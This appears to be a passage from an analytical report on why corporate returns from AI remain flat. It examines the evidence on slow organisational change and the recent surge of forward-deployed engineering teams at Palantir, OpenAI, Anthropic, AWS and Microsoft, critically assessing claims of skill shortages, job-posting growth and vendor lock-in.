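Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve. They expect models to keep improving quickly. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and want research on how to reform the institutions behind them.

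Some of the company evidence fits this view. Models improved a great deal between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, yet the share of respondents reporting an effect on profit didn't change. McKinsey classed 6% of respondents as high performers, and nearly three-quarters of them said they had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But McKinsey, which sells advice on reorganisation, relied on the 92 people in that group to report both the redesign and the profit. A company already making money from AI also has more reason to reorganise.

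The review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found is stronger evidence because it comes from records. It isn't conclusive either, since a firm could relieve the bottleneck by reorganising its reviews or by using a model whose code needs less correction.

Low returns may also be due to delay, because companies pay for tools and training before they earn anything from them. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected the revenue-based gain to reach 1.8% in 2026, the same as the gain they already perceived in 2025. The paper suggests that the revenue arrives a year late. That explanation depends on the executives' forecast, and forecasts about AI have a mixed record. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

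Surveys and accounts can also miss benefits. The NANDA report found that staff at over 90% of the companies it surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Any time these staff saved would not appear as a return on an official project. Better service may not appear either if the company charges the same price for it.

Some companies probably chose the wrong tasks. Challapally and colleagues report quick successes with narrow jobs such as reviewing contracts, but failures when companies tried to have AI run a whole purchasing process. Executives asked to divide an imaginary $100 among departments gave the largest share to sales and marketing, partly because results there are easy to count. Yet some of the clearest savings came from replacing outside contractors in the back office.

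Weak models must explain part of the NANDA result. A pilot had to end by about December 2024 for the study to measure its returns six months later, so the tools ran on models that are now at least two years old. This explanation fits McKinsey's 2026 figure less well, although many companies were surely still using older models and the survey closed too early to reflect the strongest models of late 2026.

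Rising costs could also hide a gain from AI, because profit is measured after costs. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents say that running costs have limited their organisation's use of AI.

Delay and slow reorganisation are hard to tell apart because reorganising takes time. Together they probably explain more of the flat profit figures than model quality does, at least where the task suits the model. The best test would give similar companies the same tool and have only some of them reorganise their work around it. None of these surveys included such a test. Penda Health's coaching of its clinicians came closest, but it wasn't a clean comparison, and Penda counted medical errors rather than profit.

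## The skills needed for deployment and the evidence that they are scarce

Companies that reorganise their work around a model need people who can do it, and suppliers say such people are hard to find. Deployment starts with a finished model, and most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed never retrained theirs. The skills it requires are therefore different from those for training a model, which takes huge datasets, specialised chips and a knowledge of learning algorithms.

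### Who does what on the refund assistant

An analyst first has to find out how the shoe shop actually handles refunds. The written policy may allow 14 days, while clerks give regular customers 20 and refund cheap laces without asking for them back. The analyst learns this by sitting with the clerks and asking about unusual cases. Uber did something similar in 2026, when it sent 30 engineers to work in its finance, legal and personnel departments for two weeks at a time. According to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, Uber's technology chief said nobody can automate such work from diagrams and documentation alone.

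A software engineer then connects the assistant to the orders, the policy and the payment system, and limits what it may do in each. Writing the code may be easier than getting access to the data. *Reflections on Palantir*, by nabeelqu, who spent eight years at the data-analysis company, describes pilots of 8 to 12 weeks spent almost entirely on getting access to the customer's data. Some departments owed their position to controlling a source of data and didn't want to share it. Others had real security concerns, which Palantir could ease with access rules and audit logs. At the shop, the finance manager may reasonably refuse to connect the payment account until the engineer has capped the assistant's refunds.

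Testing takes an engineer and an experienced clerk. The clerk knows which replies are acceptable, and the engineer can turn those judgements into repeatable checks. After release, an operator watches costs and failures, retests the assistant when the supplier retires a model, and switches it off if it starts making duplicate payments. Somebody also has to teach the clerks which drafts need a closer look and how to report a mistake. This training is easy to skip, but coaching probably helped at Penda Health.

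Employers often want one person who can do most of this. The head of the cloud consultancy Caylent asks for engineering excellence, fluency with AI and a high "customer IQ" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Star Caylent’s FDE Push Drives Millions In AI ROI*). People who combine such skills can be rare even if each skill is fairly common. For example, if one engineer in five has put a model into production, one in five is good with customers, and the two are unrelated, only one in 25 meets both requirements. A company can avoid much of this problem by splitting the work between two people.

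### Engineers who work inside the customer's company

A forward-deployed engineer is employed by a supplier but works inside a customer's organisation, making the supplier's product do a particular job there. The role comes from Palantir, whose early customers were intelligence and defence agencies. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) explains that even a demonstration could require weeks of security clearances, so sending engineers to customers was more practical than shipping them software. Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's chief technology officer, says he coined the title in 2007, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dates it to 2011.

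Palantir's product engineers, called "Devs", each built one capability for many customers. Its embedded engineers, called "Deltas", each worked with a single customer and brought it many capabilities. One Delta, nabeelqu, spent a year in an Airbus factory in Toulouse, where the team built software to track work orders, missing parts and quality problems. Deltas wrote quick, untidy code to solve the immediate problem. Devs then turned the useful parts into general tools for importing data, drawing charts and building small web apps. These tools became much of Foundry, the platform Palantir launched in 2016.

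*What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) defines the role as alternating between the customer's team and the supplier's core product team. Engineers at Ramp, a finance software company, do spend time on both. At Palantir, nabeelqu says, code and lessons moved between the two groups more than people did, although Rijo says Foundry drew many Deltas, as Palantir calls its forward deployed engineers, back into core engineering. Under both arrangements, the supplier can learn from one customer and sell what it learned to the next.

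AI companies took up the idea in 2025 and 2026, when they found that businesses were buying models faster than they could put them to use. OpenAI's forward-deployed engineers write code on customers' systems, which its other customer-facing engineers rarely do.

### What suppliers committed in 2026

Four suppliers announced large deployment organisations within about two months.

| Organisation | Announced | Money | Staff |
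|---|---|---|---|
| Ode, backed by Anthropic and investors | 4 May | $1.5 billion | Engineers from Fractional AI and Anthropic |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | Over $4 billion | About 150 from Tomoro at the start |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | $1 billion | Groups of five or six per customer |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |

OpenAI controls its deployment company, which has 19 investment firms and consultancies as partners (OpenAI, 2026). It agreed to buy Tomoro, an AI consultancy, to have experienced engineers from the first day. The engineers first look for where AI would help a customer most, choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, and then build and test the system on site. In July the deployment company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which brought its number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios'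 *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as businesses that lack the staff to do this themselves. In its example, engineers would work with clinicians at a group of medical practices to build tools for paperwork and insurance approvals. The venture started work under the name Ode in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026), a private equity firm that co-founded it, wrote that such engineers had been "effectively inaccessible" to most organisations. Neither announcement gives a sum, so the $1.5 billion in the table is Forrester's figure.

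Amazon promises that the customer's engineers will first watch, then build, and finally run the system alone. Microsoft offers engineers, industry specialists and help with reorganising work.

These companies know their models well, and they are paying for people to work in customers' offices, so they evidently think that customers' systems and habits are holding back sales. They are still paying to improve the models too, so they don't necessarily consider them good enough.

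The totals also overstate the spending on new engineering. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports that AWS's $1 billion includes customer credits and marketing funds. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Frontier Company looks like a revamp of existing consulting units, and that its $2.5 billion budget may not be new money. Spread over 6,000 people, that budget is about $417,000 each, perhaps two years' pay.

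### Where the figure of 2,000 comes from

The most alarming estimate, that only 2,000 engineers in the US have the skills to deploy AI, comes from Christian & Timbers, a recruitment firm that earns fees by finding such people. According to Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026), the firm estimates that 17,000 forward-deployed engineers work in the US and calls 2,000 of them "Elite" because they have consistently turned AI projects into documented results.

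This count includes only people with documented results, so it leaves out good engineers whose customers never measured the outcome, and anyone who does the same work under another title. Many successes must go undocumented, since most teams in Pan and colleagues' survey hadn't compared their agent with the alternative. Washington Technology gives no method for either number. Christian & Timbers' *The AI-Native Builder Report 2026*, published in June, describes its methods (a survey of 140 personnel and technology chiefs, and pay data from the firm's own searches), but it doesn't contain the estimate of 2,000.

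The June report also puts demand for "AI-native builders", a broader group, at 3.4 times supply. But the chart behind this figure uses a baseline of 100 in early 2023, so the ratio seems to compare how much demand and supply have grown since then. On that reading, if there were ten qualified people for every job in early 2023, there would still be about three today.

### What job postings can measure

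Many articles say that postings for forward-deployed engineers rose by 800% in 2025. Salesforce traces this to an analysis by the job site Indeed and the Financial Times, covering January to September. By comparison, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm, found that all US postings fell 5.9% in the year to 23 January 2026. But the percentage alone doesn't show how many jobs were advertised, because an 800% rise could be from 100 postings to 900 or from 5,000 to 45,000.

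Other counts use different data. IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025) and Fore's *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (2026) use data from Lightcast, a labour-data company. The investor Tunguz cites LinkedIn, and LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* uses the company's own records.

| Data | Period | Postings at the end, as a multiple of the start |
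|---|---|---|
| Indeed, cited by Salesforce | January to September 2025 | 9 |
| Lightcast, cited by IT Brew | 2023 to 2024 | 5 |
| Lightcast, cited by Fore | January–August 2025 to the same months of 2026 | Over 11 |
| Lightcast, cited by Fore | 2023 to January–August 2026 | Over 47 |
| LinkedIn, cited by Tunguz | 2023 to 2025 | 42 |
| LinkUp | Past year | Over 15 |

Postings clearly rose sharply, but these figures are inconsistent about when and by how much. The last two from Lightcast imply that postings in early and mid-2025 were only about four times their 2023 level, which is no higher than Lightcast's own figure for 2024 and about a tenth of LinkedIn's for 2025.

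The job's many titles may partly explain why counts of vacancies differ. In early September 2026, Fore put Palantir's forward-deployed vacancies at around four dozen. Five days later, Valletta Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Jobs* (2026) counted 77, across software, infrastructure, security and other variants.

Even an exact count of job postings wouldn't measure a shortage, which exists when employers can't fill jobs at the going rate. One posting can lead to ten hires or none. Some jobs are old ones with a new name, and Salesforce describes a "Success Architect" who grew into the role after her team restructured. Postings also miss people who change jobs within a company, and Quartz (2026) reports that AWS is filling some positions this way.

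### Pay, surveys and purchases

The median advertised salary in Fore's Lightcast data is over $188,000, about 30% more than the $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. A shortage could explain the gap, but so could the job's seniority and frequent travel. Christian & Timbers gives a figure of $620,000 for engineers from Palantir and the leading AI companies, but this includes shares and comes from employers who hired a recruiter to find such engineers. Rising pay for equally experienced people would be better evidence of a shortage. Advertised pay for software development as a whole rose only 2.1% in the year to December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, so any shortage is confined to a small part of the field.

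Employer surveys are weaker evidence still, because an employer who reports a shortage may just be offering too little pay. In Christian & Timbers' survey, 70% of large companies were building or planning their own forward-deployed teams, but companies that plan a team may never hire one. The firm's most useful figure is that senior "AI-native" jobs take at least 54 days longer to fill than comparable jobs. This is close to a direct measure of scarcity, but it again comes from a recruiter and doesn't cover forward-deployed engineers specifically.

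OpenAI's purchases are probably better evidence of scarcity, since buying a company is an expensive way to recruit. But Tomoro also brought customers, including the supermarket chain Tesco, and experience of running systems for them. Other evidence suggests the skills are less scarce. Palantir hires people with as little as a year's work experience, according to Orosz, so a good programmer can evidently learn the work on the job. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also predicts that engineers who join the separate companies set up by OpenAI and Anthropic won't receive shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be surprising if those engineers were almost impossible to replace.

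People who have put several AI systems into production are probably scarce, since few companies were doing this work three years ago. Nobody has shown how many more are needed or how long it would take to train them.

### Results from embedded projects

The most concrete results from embedding engineers come from Uber, where 16 small teams worked inside its departments over two months. The time needed to produce one financial report fell from two days to 10 minutes, and the time needed to divide money among 150 cities fell from 15 hours to 30 minutes. Forrester doesn't say how the other projects turned out or whether the faster work was as accurate. The engineers were also Uber's own employees, so the example supports embedding engineers but not necessarily hiring them from a supplier.

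Suppliers' own examples are weaker evidence. Amazon says that an earlier AWS team helped the taxi company Lyft resolve drivers' problems 87% faster. Amazon's newer work for the National Football League reached the public within weeks, and the league calls the response "measurable from day one" but gives no figures. Microsoft also gives no figures for a research tool it built with the London Stock Exchange Group. Palantir shareholder nabeelqu credits the company's software with helping Airbus build A350s four times as fast, but Airbus was expanding production anyway.

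None of these projects had a comparison group, and suppliers choose which successes to publish. The NANDA report compares outside partners with internal projects, but the comparison is too uneven to make up for these weaknesses.

### A sales method that ties customers in

Embedded engineers help to sell software. Orosz found that many start-ups offer one to customers who are unsure whether they can use the product, and Ramp advertised for someone to help "close exciting deals". At Salesforce, customers could at first get these engineers only if their account executive nominated them, and the service was free. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, describes Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor to the big consulting firms. An independent consultant can recommend any model, whereas Ode exists to deploy Claude.

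The work can also make it expensive for a customer to leave a vendor. Forrester warns that a platform gets harder to replace as a company's data, workflows and knowledge build up around it. AWS's engineers turn a customer's business rules into a structured database that agents can read, and store it in the customer's own AWS account. The customer owns the database but would still have to rebuild at least some of it to move to another cloud.

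Suppliers deny that they want to lock customers in. Microsoft says customers shouldn't depend on one model and offers several, though all of them run on Microsoft's platform. AWS promises to make customers self-sufficient, but the promise would be more convincing with figures on how many run their systems alone a year later. A supplier's engineers can do useful work and also help sell its products, as Palantir's have long done. A buyer can limit the risk of lock-in by keeping its own copies of the test cases, instructions and business rules, which would be the hardest things to recreate with another supplier.

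### Unfinished products and better agents

Mahesh Kumar, marketing chief of the data-software company Acceldata, argues in TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* that demand for these engineers is a sign of immature products. In his view, a supplier hasn't finished its job if every customer needs specialists to assemble the connections and checks by hand, and the number of specialists should fall as products mature.

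Palantir's history partly supports this. Until about 2016 it had more Deltas than conventional software engineers, and then Foundry took over much of their manual work. nabeelqu notes that Palantir's gross margin was 80% by 2023, compared with 32% at the consultancy Accenture. But in September 2026, ten years after Foundry's launch, about a quarter of Palantir's vacancies were still for forward-deployed roles. A mature product evidently reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it, at least for customers as complicated as Palantir's. The shoe shop has simpler needs and should look for a finished refund product before it hires anyone. The Chinese online sellers benefited in a similar way from tools that their platform had already connected.

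Forrester also expects suppliers' engineers to be temporary, but for a different reason. It thinks companies will employ their own permanent teams, as Uber does. Companies would then still need the engineers' skills after the engineers left.

AI may also take over the integration work. Amazon says its agents, checked and guided by engineers, speed up every phase of a project and cut deployments from months to days. Meurer (2026), in *The Dirty Secret of Forward Deployed Engineering*, expects coding agents to make ordinary product teams responsible for customers' results. Yet AWS's formula allows 45 hours for a prototype and 45 days for the whole engagement. If that is typical, most of the time goes on work after the prototype, and faster coding can shorten only part of that work. For example, an agent can write the connection to the shop's payment system, but somebody still has to persuade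 the finance manager to allow it.

The surge in postings came while coding agents were improving quickly, but it doesn't refute the idea that AI will replace these engineers. Cheaper integration makes more projects worth trying, which can raise the demand for engineers for a time. Agents will probably take over the coding first. They will take longer to learn workplace practices, such as the clerks ignoring the 14-day rule, unless somebody writes them down where an agent can read them.
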